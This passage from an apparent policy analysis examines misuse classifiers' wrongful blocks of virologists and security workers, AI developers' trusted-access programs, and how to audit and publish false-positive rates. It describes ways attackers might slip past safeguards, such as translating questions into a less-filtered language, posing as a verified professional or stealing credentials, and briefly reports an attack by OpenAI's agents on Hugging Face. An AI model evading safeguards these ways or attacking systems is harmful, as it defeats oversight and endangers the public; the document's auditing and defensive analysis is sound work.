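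Hellman, following the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, suggests making errors less harmful. If a high-risk score led to support instead of jail, a higher false-positive rate for black defendants would matter less. The developer of a misuse classifier could make errors less harmful by using the most capable fallback model that is safe for the topic, having a person review a disputed block within a day, or refunding users for requests that its strongest model didn't answer.

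Explaining refusals would burden a developer less than most of these measures. Risse and Zeckhauser argue that police should tell everyone why they profile, and make clear to the people they stop that a stop doesn't make them suspects. Most refusals give virologists no such explanation. Anthropic has said publicly that Fable 5.1 restricts virology, so telling users that a question was blocked under that restriction would give attackers little new information. Naming the exact phrase or score that triggered the block would give them much more.

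None of this requires equal false-positive rates, so it avoids most of the missed attacks that equalizing them would cause. But a refund can't restore a month of lost research, and it doesn't help patients who would have benefited from the work.

### When blocking defenders adds to the danger

The strongest objection to treating wrongful blocks as a burden only on the people blocked is that they can also harm others, including patients. Virologists help develop vaccines and tests, and security workers fix the flaws that attackers use. If a safeguard slows this work, it may make the next disaster worse.

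An invented example shows how harmful delays to medical research would have to be to cancel out the lives that blocks save. Suppose deliberate attacks would kill an average of 1,000 people a year and natural outbreaks 9,000. Blocks that prevent a tenth of the deaths from attacks save 100 lives. Vaccines help against both attacks and natural outbreaks, so delaying research could raise deaths from both. If the delay raises the remaining deaths by just over 1%, it causes as many deaths as the blocks prevent. If attacks would kill 9,000 and natural outbreaks 1,000, the delay would have to raise the remaining deaths by about 10% to cancel out the benefit.

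Whether the unequal burden is unfair depends on how much worse an engineered pandemic could be than a natural one, and on how much the model helps attackers and defenders. The better the restricted model is than the alternatives, the more blocking hinders defenders and the more attackers it stops. Defenders may also find it harder than attackers to switch models. But many laboratories can work on a vaccine, so delaying one of them may matter little, while a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe.

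Campbell and colleagues found that safeguards can block defensive work, as did LatchBio, but neither measured whether the refusals delayed a patch or a treatment. Someone who gets a refusal may do the work another way.

Even a developer that cares only about preventing catastrophes has a reason to wrongly block fewer people whose work reduces the danger. It would start with the people whose work helps most, who may not be the ones it blocks most often. For example, it might prioritize a team developing an Ebola test over a lecturer preparing a class on how viruses evolve, even if the classifier blocked more of the lecturer's questions.

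## How trusted-access programs change who is blocked

A trusted-access program lets a developer answer a team working on an Ebola test and still refuse an attacker who sends the same question. People or organizations apply, and the developer checks who they are and what they do, then lifts some safeguards on the accounts it approves.

If the policy deliberately blocks a virologist's questions about viral surface proteins, a trusted-access program may be her best hope, because she could get an answer with an approved account.

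Trusted-access programs move some errors from the classifier to the admission decision. If the developer rejects an honest virologist, the classifier keeps blocking her. The same happens if she never hears of the program or works in a country it doesn't cover. The developer can also mistakenly approve an attacker, who then faces weaker safeguards than before.

AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, reports that Claude's safeguards blocked its author's defensive work on a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. After Anthropic approved the author's application, the work could go ahead, although "nothing about the worm changed." The author thinks the reviewers weighed identity, public output and stated purpose. If so, an equally honest researcher who has published nothing would have less to show them.

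### Matching the proof to the topic

Wybitul, who posed the question about surface proteins, proposed in 2025 that developers restrict answers by topic and open each topic to people with the right credentials. Experts would start by dividing a field into categories of risk. Existing biosafety rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to go into more detail. For one dangerous pathogen, they might rate separately how to obtain it, grow it, purify it and run the specialized equipment. The developer would then choose the proof that each category requires:

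| Risk | Example | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

A commercial identity check costs less than $2 per person. It deters some attackers and leaves a record for investigators, but it can't show that someone is a biologist.

While the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns the answer to a category, and the system checks whether the user has the proof required for that category. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and show the user which proof is required. If the classification is uncertain, the system can log the exchange and run an extra safety review before the user sees anything.

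The classifier could be a separate program, like the ones Anthropic uses. Wybitul also suggests a design, so far only theoretical, in which a model stores its virology knowledge in a separate module. The system would check the user's credentials whenever the module switched on. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid the check would also lose access to that knowledge.

Wybitul argues that verification can help legitimate users without making any of them worse off, as long as developers require it only for requests they would otherwise refuse. A blocked scientist can then verify or accept the refusal she would have received anyway. The argument is convincing if the rules for unverified users stay the same. But once the best-connected scientists have approved accounts, they have less reason to complain about the default safeguards, and the developer may feel freer to tighten them.

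Wybitul would also require verification for some questions that models now answer, because an attacker can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts. He estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But those queries come largely from people who study pathogens, and nearly all of their work-related questions could require verification.

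Wybitul acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that some countries don't issue the certificates a developer might ask for. He suggests that developers approve researchers in those countries by hand. A more basic limitation is that a biosafety certificate shows that someone can handle a pathogen safely, not that they mean well.

### OpenAI's program for security workers

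OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), security teams that needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only program.

By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 for tasks such as reviewing and patching code. Approved users could also get help analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorized penetration testing and exploit development, and required stronger checks. When reviewing applications, OpenAI considered the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use. It also considered how much the applicant could strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which has little to do with how dangerous the applicant is. That criterion favours someone who maintains software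 used by millions over an equally trustworthy consultant who protects three dental practices.

The program is now part of OpenAI Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. To get Blue, an individual must have a paid plan, pass an identity check, turn on OpenAI's strictest account-security setting and use a physical security key. The key is a small device that proves who is signing in, and a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. People who already had access had until October 1, 2026, to meet the new security requirements.

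OpenAI turns down anyone whose identity check shows they are under 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. Support staff can't overturn a rejection or give details of the checks behind it.

Blue access reduces refusals on two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra, the model OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Red requires a separate approval, which OpenAI describes as belonging to an organization. Those organizations need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model.

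Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. OpenAI still prohibits stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing. Its systems may also block an approved user's request if it looks high-risk or too ambiguous. Organizations may use the program only for their own staff, and OpenAI counts helping any sanctioned entity as abuse.

People can also lose access through no fault of their own. After finding and correcting a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the individual Blue accounts the problem had affected. It apologized and invited the account holders to reapply, but under the current requirements and with no guarantee of approval. A security worker who had planned work around the program could have been put back under the default safeguards.

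### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one level of access, which relaxed safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. Penetration testers could apply to have blocks on dual-use work lifted, but work such as writing ransomware stayed blocked. Anthropic said in an earlier guide to the program, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered an appeal form.

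Anthropic had also been giving its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards than the Fable models, to organizations that protect critical software. It had launched this scheme, Project Glasswing, on April 7. On October 6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company expanded the verification program and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the new tiers:

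| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Two weeks, though demand has made reviews slower |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

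All three tiers require a paid account. An individual shows an original government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its registration details, describes its security work and confirms that its staff use multi-factor sign-in and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant sign-in and no longer allows long-lived API keys.

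For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for background checks and company-controlled devices. A testing firm can prove its experience with a recognized accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly listed vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, describes its services publicly and has recent evidence of client work. A tester without those credentials who started her own company six months ago would still have to wait.

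Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some of the work their tier allows.

Anthropic has tested how much the tiers change what gets through. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with many steps, and ran each one five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

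| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Most of the blocks under Defense Access were probably deliberate, because the benchmark resembles the offensive work that the tier excludes. The results therefore don't measure how well Defense Access works for malware analysis, but they do show how much can depend on admission. An independent penetration tester can apply only for Defense Access, so the safeguards would stop almost everything she tried on tasks like these, while a tester doing the same tasks at an approved firm might never see a block.

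### Biology programs for institutions

Biologists have fewer ways in, and most of them depend on an institution:

| Program | Who may apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a research purpose that fits their mission | Legitimate biology work on OpenAI's main models |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
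| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Organizations doing advanced research, including selected US government and allied partners | A model built for the life sciences |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists, with access going to organizations that Anthropic has vetted | Mythos 5.2's advanced biology abilities |

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, an organizational affiliation and the authority to apply on the organization's behalf. The application form also covers the organization's internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, separation of duties for staff with special privileges, and a named person who watches for insider threats. An approved organization must report any suspected misuse of its access within 24 hours and, unless the law prevents it, cover third parties' claims if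 someone uses that access in breach of the terms.

OpenAI may approve a broad range of work under this program, including vaccine development, diagnostics, public health and scientific education that an institution supervises. A university could therefore get access for a virology course, but a student on the course couldn't apply alone.

The special access program is for a narrower group. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work, and still blocks help with weapons for approved institutions. An institution has to get the application form through its OpenAI account representative, so a laboratory without a service agreement can't apply.

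GPT-Rosalind has a more open route for people building defences. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for trusted developers to use the model on tools for tasks such as detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders. Universities, nonprofits, companies and other qualified research teams anywhere in the world may apply. In the same announcement, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions. It also gave access to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics.

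Anthropic opened its biology program in stages. When it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic said it had set up a program with the US government for Mythos 5.1 and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. When announcing free subscriptions for researchers, it said the first participants had enrolled. When Anthropic released a newer model, described in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

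Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a verified scientist mainly gains fewer blocks. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average gain from verification on this benchmark is less than one percentage point, but for a virologist whose work consists mostly of the blocked tasks, the model could be useless without it.

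Anthropic's free subscriptions for scientists are not a trusted-access program, because they don't change the safeguards. Anthropic offered 10,000 seats to scientists around the world, and the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution has to register for them. When Anthropic announced the offer, biologists and chemists with a seat were still limited to Opus models for their professional work.

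### People the rules leave out

Independent researchers can get trusted access more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both let individuals apply for the lower cyber tier, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic may accept those with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Only organizations can apply to OpenAI's biology research program, so an independent virologist is ineligible even with a long publication record.

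A small laboratory may be eligible for trusted access and still struggle to meet the conditions. OpenAI's form mentions separating duties among privileged staff, which a professor's group of three could hardly do. One member could monitor for insider threats, but she would be one of the three people she had to monitor. If the laboratory belongs to a university, the university may already have these controls. A three-person start-up would have to create them, and would also have to agree to cover claims that could bankrupt it.

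Students also depend on their institutions for access. The college students Campbell and colleagues studied were defending live systems, which is the kind of work Defense Access covers. A university can apply for that tier, and on a Team plan the access extends to every user. A student whose university hasn't applied needs her own paid plan and perhaps a record of vulnerability reports, which people usually build by doing the work she wants help with.

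Individuals can't get Daybreak Blue without OpenAI's strictest security setting, which isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts. Employees with these accounts have to persuade their employer to apply.

Location affects access most for the most capable models. The order of June 12, 2026, that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the ban applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, with the government's approval, for a set of US organizations. A security team in Brazil that had passed every check could have lost access for a reason unrelated to its conduct.

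The programs are partly open to the rest of the world. Anthropic had earlier extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries, and Rosalind Biodefense accepts applications globally. But Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and OpenAI's offer to governments covers only the United States and its allies. A Nigerian public-health institute that studies Lassa fever could apply to build a defensive tool with GPT-Rosalind, but its access to the model as a government partner would depend partly on whether OpenAI counts Nigeria as an ally.

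### A lower average and a wider gap

Verification can lower a profession's average false-positive rate without helping many of its members. Suppose 1,000 virologists each send 100 harmless requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks 31% of them, close to the rate in the earlier bell-curve example. The developer then verifies 60% of the virologists, and their false-positive rate falls to 2%. The average for all 1,000 falls to 13.6%, but the 400 unverified virologists still have 31% of their requests blocked.

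| | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified virologists | 60,000 | 1,200 | 2% |
| Unverified virologists | 40,000 | 12,400 | 31% |
| All virologists | 100,000 | 13,600 | 13.6% |

The average wrongful-block rate for virologists falls from 31% to 13.6%, but the rate for unverified virologists hasn't changed, and they now receive 91% of the wrongful blocks. A developer that reported only the average would hide this disparity.

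A lenient threshold for verified virologists misses far fewer attacks than one for anyone who claims to be a virologist. In the bell-curve example, the strict threshold missed about 16 of 100 attacks, and the lenient one missed about 69 once every attacker posed as a virologist. If the developer checks identities and only five of the 100 attackers pass, the classifier misses about 19. If checks work that well, they remove most of the objection to leniency.

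Who gets verified matters as much as how many. Suppose 600 of the virologists work at large institutes and 400 in small laboratories or on their own, and the 600 approvals fall as follows:

| | Large institutes | Small laboratories and independents |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 600 | 400 |
| Applied | 580 | 50 |
| Approved | 560 | 40 |
| Share of applicants approved | 97% | 80% |
| Share of all virologists approved | 93% | 10% |
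| False-positive rate | 3.9% | 28.1% |

Before the program, both groups had a false-positive rate of 31%. The program has made nobody worse off, but it has created a gap of about 24 percentage points between them. Ending the program would remove the gap without helping anyone, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize. The better remedy is to find out why so few people from small laboratories apply.

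### Measuring who gets in

Most of the difference in access between the two groups comes from people who never applied. Approval rates alone, at 97% for one group and 80% for the other, could therefore make the program look only slightly uneven. An audit of admission has to start by estimating how many people in each group could use the program. Application records don't contain this number, but the developer could survey professional societies or count the accounts that its classifiers often flag for biology.

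The auditor would then count how many people in each group started an application, how many abandoned it at the identity check or the security key step, and how many the developer approved for each tier. The auditor would also check whether approved users received the access, a step that is easy to overlook. On many of Anthropic's products, an administrator has to assign the access to a role or workspace after approval, so a scientist whose employer was approved may still face the default safeguards if no one has done this.

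Waiting times can exclude people as well. An analyst dealing with a break-in may need help within hours, so even a two-day decision would come too late unless her employer had applied in advance. A penetration tester could lose a contract if the review takes longer than two weeks. Anthropic reduces this problem by giving Red Team applicants Defense Access during the review if they qualify for it. An auditor should report the slowest decisions for each group as well as the typical ones, since the median wait could be two days even if a tenth of applicants waited a month.

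Reasons for rejection would show whether a gap between groups came from the rules or the reviewers. "No registered organization" reflects a rule that the developer could change, while "insufficient evidence of security work" reflects a judgement on which two reviewers might disagree. OpenAI's support staff can't give rejected applicants the details of the checks, so they can't tell which kind of reason applied. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, so an auditor could compare how often each group reapplies and succeeds. A group whose members often succeed on the second attempt has probably had many mistaken rejections.

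The companies' program guides give little of this information. Anthropic gives the target times in the table above and admits that some rejections will be mistakes, but doesn't say how many. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts its verification problem affected. Neither company's guides give the number of applications, the share approved, or a breakdown by country or type of institution. The gaps in the invented example are therefore possibilities to check, and the real programs could be much more even.

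The selective-labels problem also makes it hard to check whether a rejection was mistaken, because the developer never learns what a rejected applicant would have done. The developer could give a random sample of rejected applications to a second team with more time to decide again. It could also test paired applications that differ only in the applicant's country or employer. The developer would have to arrange this second test itself, since OpenAI's biology terms treat false information on the form as a serious breach.

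A verification program also gives auditors of the classifier a group of users whose purpose the developer has already checked. The developer could run its default classifier on approved virologists' requests without blocking any, then count how many it would have blocked. The result would only approximate the false-positive rate for unverified virologists, who may work on different problems or write in different languages.

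### Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders

Some legitimate people will fail any check strict enough to be useful, because a developer that admits everyone who seems honest will eventually admit an attacker. An attacker may have stolen a virologist's password or may actually be a virologist. The extortionist mentioned earlier claimed to have earned bug bounties, which help security researchers qualify. The scientists Anthropic banned worked at real institutions, so checking their affiliations alone wouldn't have kept them out.

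Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes the dilemma Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model. Giving too few organizations access would keep others from preparing for the coming wave of AI-powered attacks, but giving it to too many might let hostile hackers or governments get hold of the model.

The bell-curve example helps show when a strict check is worth the additional wrongful blocks. Suppose 1,000 honest virologists and 10 attackers apply. A loose check approves 950 virologists and three attackers, while a strict check approves 600 virologists and one attacker. If each virologist sends 100 harmless requests, the strict check leads to about 10,000 more wrongful blocks, because 350 more virologists still face the 31% block rate. It also rejects two more attackers. Approval would have raised each one's chance of getting an attack past the classifier from 16% to 69%,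 so if each tries once, the strict check prevents about one missed attack on average.

The strict check is therefore better if one missed attack does more harm than about 10,000 wrongful blocks. Many people would readily agree that an attack with a biological weapon does. Most cyberattacks do far less damage, which helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic let individuals into their lower cyber tiers but run their biology programs mainly for institutions.

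This justifies a requirement only if the requirement keeps attackers out. A physical security key makes an account much harder to steal, and anyone who can buy one can meet the rule. Background checks and a named person watching for misuse address dishonest insiders. An existing service agreement is weaker evidence. It gives OpenAI a known customer to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that the customer's scientists are more honest than those at a laboratory without such an agreement. An applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem is weaker evidence too. Selecting for that ability may be a sensible way to ration scarce places, but it isn't a safety reason to turn down the consultant with three dental practices.

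Developers can also admit more people by limiting the harm from admitting the wrong person. Anthropic caps the number of users in its higher tiers and requires most participants to let it store their data so that it can look for misuse. This monitoring might let a developer safely approve an independent researcher it would otherwise have to reject. But the storage requirement may exclude a hospital that has promised not to let outside companies keep its data, unless the hospital already has an exemption. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control, which would help a hospital with its own technical staff more than a researcher working alone.

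## Who could run the audit and what could be published

A virologist who wants to know how often Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks people in her field won't find the figure in Anthropic's announcements. Anthropic could estimate it from its own logs. Outsiders could send test questions or ask scientists to share their blocked requests, and an independent auditor could work inside the company. Each design measures something different:

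| Design | What it measures best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own logs | How often the classifier flags real traffic, by country or type of account | Users' purposes, and any data the developer doesn't keep |
| Matched test prompts from outsiders | Whether a stated institution, country or language changes the outcome | How often real users get blocked |
| Volunteers who share requests | Wrongful blocks in the real work of people with a known purpose | People who don't volunteer, and attackers |
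| Auditor inside the company | Everything in the logs, plus scores, thresholds and attack tests | Whatever the developer doesn't record or won't show |

### Logs, volunteers and inside access

The developer has by far the most data, and it can tell which layer of its system refused a request. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter's block replaces the model's reply, so no request can count as both a block and a refusal by the model. Whoever runs the filter can count its blocks by searching for the fixed message it returns. An outsider sees only that the system refused, unless the provider marks the filter's blocks.

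A developer can't tell from its logs which users were honest, but this matters less for estimating a group's false-positive rate than for judging a single block. If at most one virology request in 1,000 is harmful, the share of virology requests flagged is within 0.1 percentage points of the false-positive rate. A developer that flagged 30% of these requests would then know that it had flagged about 30% of the benign ones. However, nobody knows how rare attacks are, and this estimate doesn't distinguish classifier errors from policy blocks.

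Volunteers can explain what they were working on, but the auditor also needs each volunteer's complete request history for some period, or at least a count of all requests, to calculate how often the classifier blocks them. If 50 virologists submit 200 blocked requests, the classifier blocked half of their requests if they made 400 in total, but only one in 200 if they made 40,000. Inviting a random sample of a professional society's members would work better than an open call, which would mostly attract people with a grievance.

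An auditor inside the company could combine these sources, for example by comparing volunteers' blocks with the classifier's scores. Some outside reviewers already get material that the public doesn't. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It saw a version of the report containing five passages that the public version omits, and a nonpublic document that included some results of internal monitoring.

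Inside access also makes the auditor depend on the company. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face used about $400,000 of API credits. OpenAI provided them free, according to a news article posted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor of misuse classifiers might need less computing but would still depend on the developer for complete logs.

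### The same question from two laboratories

Matched prompts need no inside access. An auditor could start with a harmless task, such as this one: "I work at a university hospital in Boston. Our test for Lassa antibodies gives high background readings. Which controls should we add?" The auditor would then change one detail at a time:

- **Country:** "Boston" becomes "Lagos".
- **Institution:** "a university hospital" becomes "a three-person company".
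- **Language:** a translator who knows laboratory terms puts the question into French, and a second translator checks it.

Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 such tasks, each in a Boston version and a Lagos version. The system blocks both versions of 15 tasks, only the Lagos version of 25 and only the Boston version of 5, so the false-positive rates are 4% for Lagos and 2% for Boston. The evidence for a difference comes from the 30 tasks with different outcomes. If the city made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur less than once in a thousand such tests.

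Some pairs will get different outcomes by chance. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend controlling the model's random settings in paired tests. Outsiders usually can't do this on a commercial service, but they can send some identical questions twice to see how often the outcome changes. They should also phrase each task in several ways. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a study in which changing "a person" to "one person" altered the mix of people that image generators drew.

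The auditor's accounts can distort the results. OpenAI might flag an account that sends hundreds of questions about Lassa as high risk, and Astra would then refuse more of its dual-use requests. Spreading the questions over many accounts could look like distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by querying it. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts. The auditor could ask the developer for permission, but a developer that knows the auditor's accounts could treat them better than others.

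Alternatively, hospital scientists in Boston and Lagos could send the questions from their own accounts. This would also test the effect of the account's real location, which an auditor working from one office would miss.

### How many benign requests an audit needs

Auditors can calculate the sample they need before they start. To distinguish false-positive rates of p₁ and p₂, they need about this many independent benign requests in each group:

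n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the audit will report a difference in about 5% of cases where none exists. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time.

| False-positive rates to distinguish | Benign requests needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
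| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | 47,000 |

A small university team could therefore find large gaps like those in the biology benchmarks. Only a developer is likely to have enough data to compare groups whose rates are near the 0.05% average that Cunningham and colleagues reported. Even if the groups' rates were 2% and 4%, an audit of ten fields in five countries would need 57,000 requests.

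Matched prompts can reduce the sample an auditor needs, because both versions in a pair describe the same task. If the version blocked more often is blocked every time the other is, about 400 pairs are enough to distinguish a 2% block rate from a 4% one. If blocks on the two versions are unrelated, the auditor still needs about 1,140 pairs.

Twenty volunteer virologists who send 57 requests each also provide 1,140, but one person's requests tend to concern the same project, so their outcomes may be correlated. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per person and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the auditor needs about 7,500 requests from 130 virologists who send 57 each, or about 2,170 from 217 virologists who send ten each. A specialty with only 100 members in a country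 could not provide either sample.

### Why missed attacks rarely have a breakdown

A classifier that catches all 300 attacks in a test could still have a miss rate of about 1%, because a classifier with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need to run about 3,000 attacks without a miss.

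Dividing the 300 attacks among ten groups leaves 30 in each, and a group with no misses could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. Testing whether one group's rate is 1% and another's 2% would take about 2,300 attacks in each. (For an attack, the "group" is the one the attacker pretends to belong to.)

The attacks also have to be independent. Fifty rewordings of one jailbreak may all fail for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than 50 different approaches. If an expert needs an hour to devise each new attack, 300 would take seven or eight weeks full-time. Ten groups of 300 would take about a year and a half, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the classifier.

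Most audits will therefore have to report false positives by group but only a single miss rate for everyone, with its margin of error. They can still detect a large increase in missed attacks. In the earlier bell-curve example, cutting virologists' false-positive rate to 10% raised the share of attacks missed from about 16% to 41%. Testing about 50 attacks at each threshold would usually reveal an increase that large. When a developer relaxes the safeguards for one group, it makes sense to run most of the test attacks against that group's safeguards.

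### Data the developer doesn't keep

Comparing groups of users requires information about them, but the best way to protect their privacy is often not to collect it. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, for example, a developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers, so an auditor can't read them later to check whether the classifier wrongly blocked that customer's virologists.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system is meant to protect against misuse while keeping data private in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, in fields including healthcare and the public sector, and plans to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

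Customers missing from the developer's logs could bias an audit. Suppose half of all virologists work at hospitals that don't let the developer keep their data, and the other half have ordinary accounts. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly blocks 40% of requests from the first half and 10% from the second. If both halves send equally many requests, the overall false-positive rate is 25%, but an audit of the logs would find 10%. Trusted-access programs could add to the bias. Anthropic requires most participants to let it store their data, so the virologists with the fewest blocks may be the easiest to study.

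A developer could keep counts instead of text. For each type of customer, the system would count how many requests the classifier screened and how many it flagged. This would give flag rates without storing anyone's research, but nobody could later check whether a flag was correct.

Customers could do that check themselves. A hospital that holds its own data could run an auditor's program on it, ask its virologists about the blocked requests and return only the totals. Its staff would know the purpose of the work better than Anthropic would. Anthropic presents the new safeguards as a way to detect misuse, not to audit false positives, so hospitals would have to agree to the extra work.

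Even group results can identify people. If auditors report that the classifier flagged 60% of requests from Lassa researchers at institutes in one small country, colleagues may know who those researchers are. Auditors can withhold results for groups with fewer than, say, 20 people. This protects the researchers, but it also hides the results for some of the small specialties that an overall average already hides.

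### What a published table would give an attacker

Suppose a developer reports that its classifier flags 30% of benign virology questions in English and 2% of the same questions in Portuguese. A Brazilian virologist would welcome the lower rate, but an attacker who saw these figures would translate their questions into Portuguese. This is the strongest case for secrecy, because an attacker can switch languages very easily.

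A table showing false positive rates of 30% for virologists and 0.1% for students doesn't help an attacker much. He could have guessed the difference, and claiming to be a student won't make a question about altering a virus look less like virology. A low rate for verified users doesn't help him much either unless he can pass the check. The risk of publishing a breakdown therefore depends largely on how easily an attacker can pass as a member of a group with a lower rate.

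A low false-positive rate in Portuguese also doesn't prove that a classifier is lenient, since the classifier might be better at recognizing attacks in Portuguese. An attacker would learn much more from detailed miss rates than from false-positive rates, so developers have a good reason to publish false-positive rates and keep detailed miss rates private.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Anthropic announced that cyber false positives had fallen by 60% and biology blocks on elementary questions by 85%, but it did not give the starting rates. An 85% fall could take a rate from 20% to 3%, or from 1% to 0.15%. A hospital deciding whether to build a tool on Fable 5.1 needs to know which. Attackers can already read benchmarks such as *RefusalBench*, which lists refusal rates by task for named models.

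**Coarse bands** would give users a rough false-positive rate for their profession. A developer could report each rate as under 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20%, or above 20%. Virologists with a 31% rate would learn that they were in the worst band, but they wouldn't see an improvement from 60% to 25%. Bands don't solve the Portuguese problem, because 2% and 30% would still fall into different bands. Bands hide small differences but reveal the large ones that attackers want most, so they are safer for broad professions than for combinations of language and topic.

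**Delayed release** gives the developer time to fix a weakness before describing it. Security researchers often delay publishing software flaws for the same reason. Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards in July, August and September 2026, so a table published three months late could describe a classifier that no longer exists. That would make the table less useful to attackers, but also to anyone choosing a model today. Even an old table could expose a current weakness if the next classifier learned from the same few Portuguese examples.

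**Disclosing only to auditors** protects the details best. The auditor would see the full table and publish a short finding, such as that no profession had a false-positive rate above 10%. Users would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, which is harder when the auditor relies on the company for data and computing.

A developer could combine these options. It could publish bands for broad professions immediately, show auditors the results by language and topic, and release those results after fixing any weakness they reveal. The last step would need a deadline, because otherwise an unfixed weakness could keep the results secret indefinitely.

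### What the new laws and pledges require

In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on outside review of AI. None of the audit or transparency reports the laws describe has to give false-positive rates, overall or by group.

Illinois comes closest to requiring the kind of access an audit would need. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

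The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an engrossed bill that was an earlier version of the law, gives auditors access to unredacted versions of published documents and any other material they reasonably need. The developer may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may limit their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and explain its redactions as far as it safely can.

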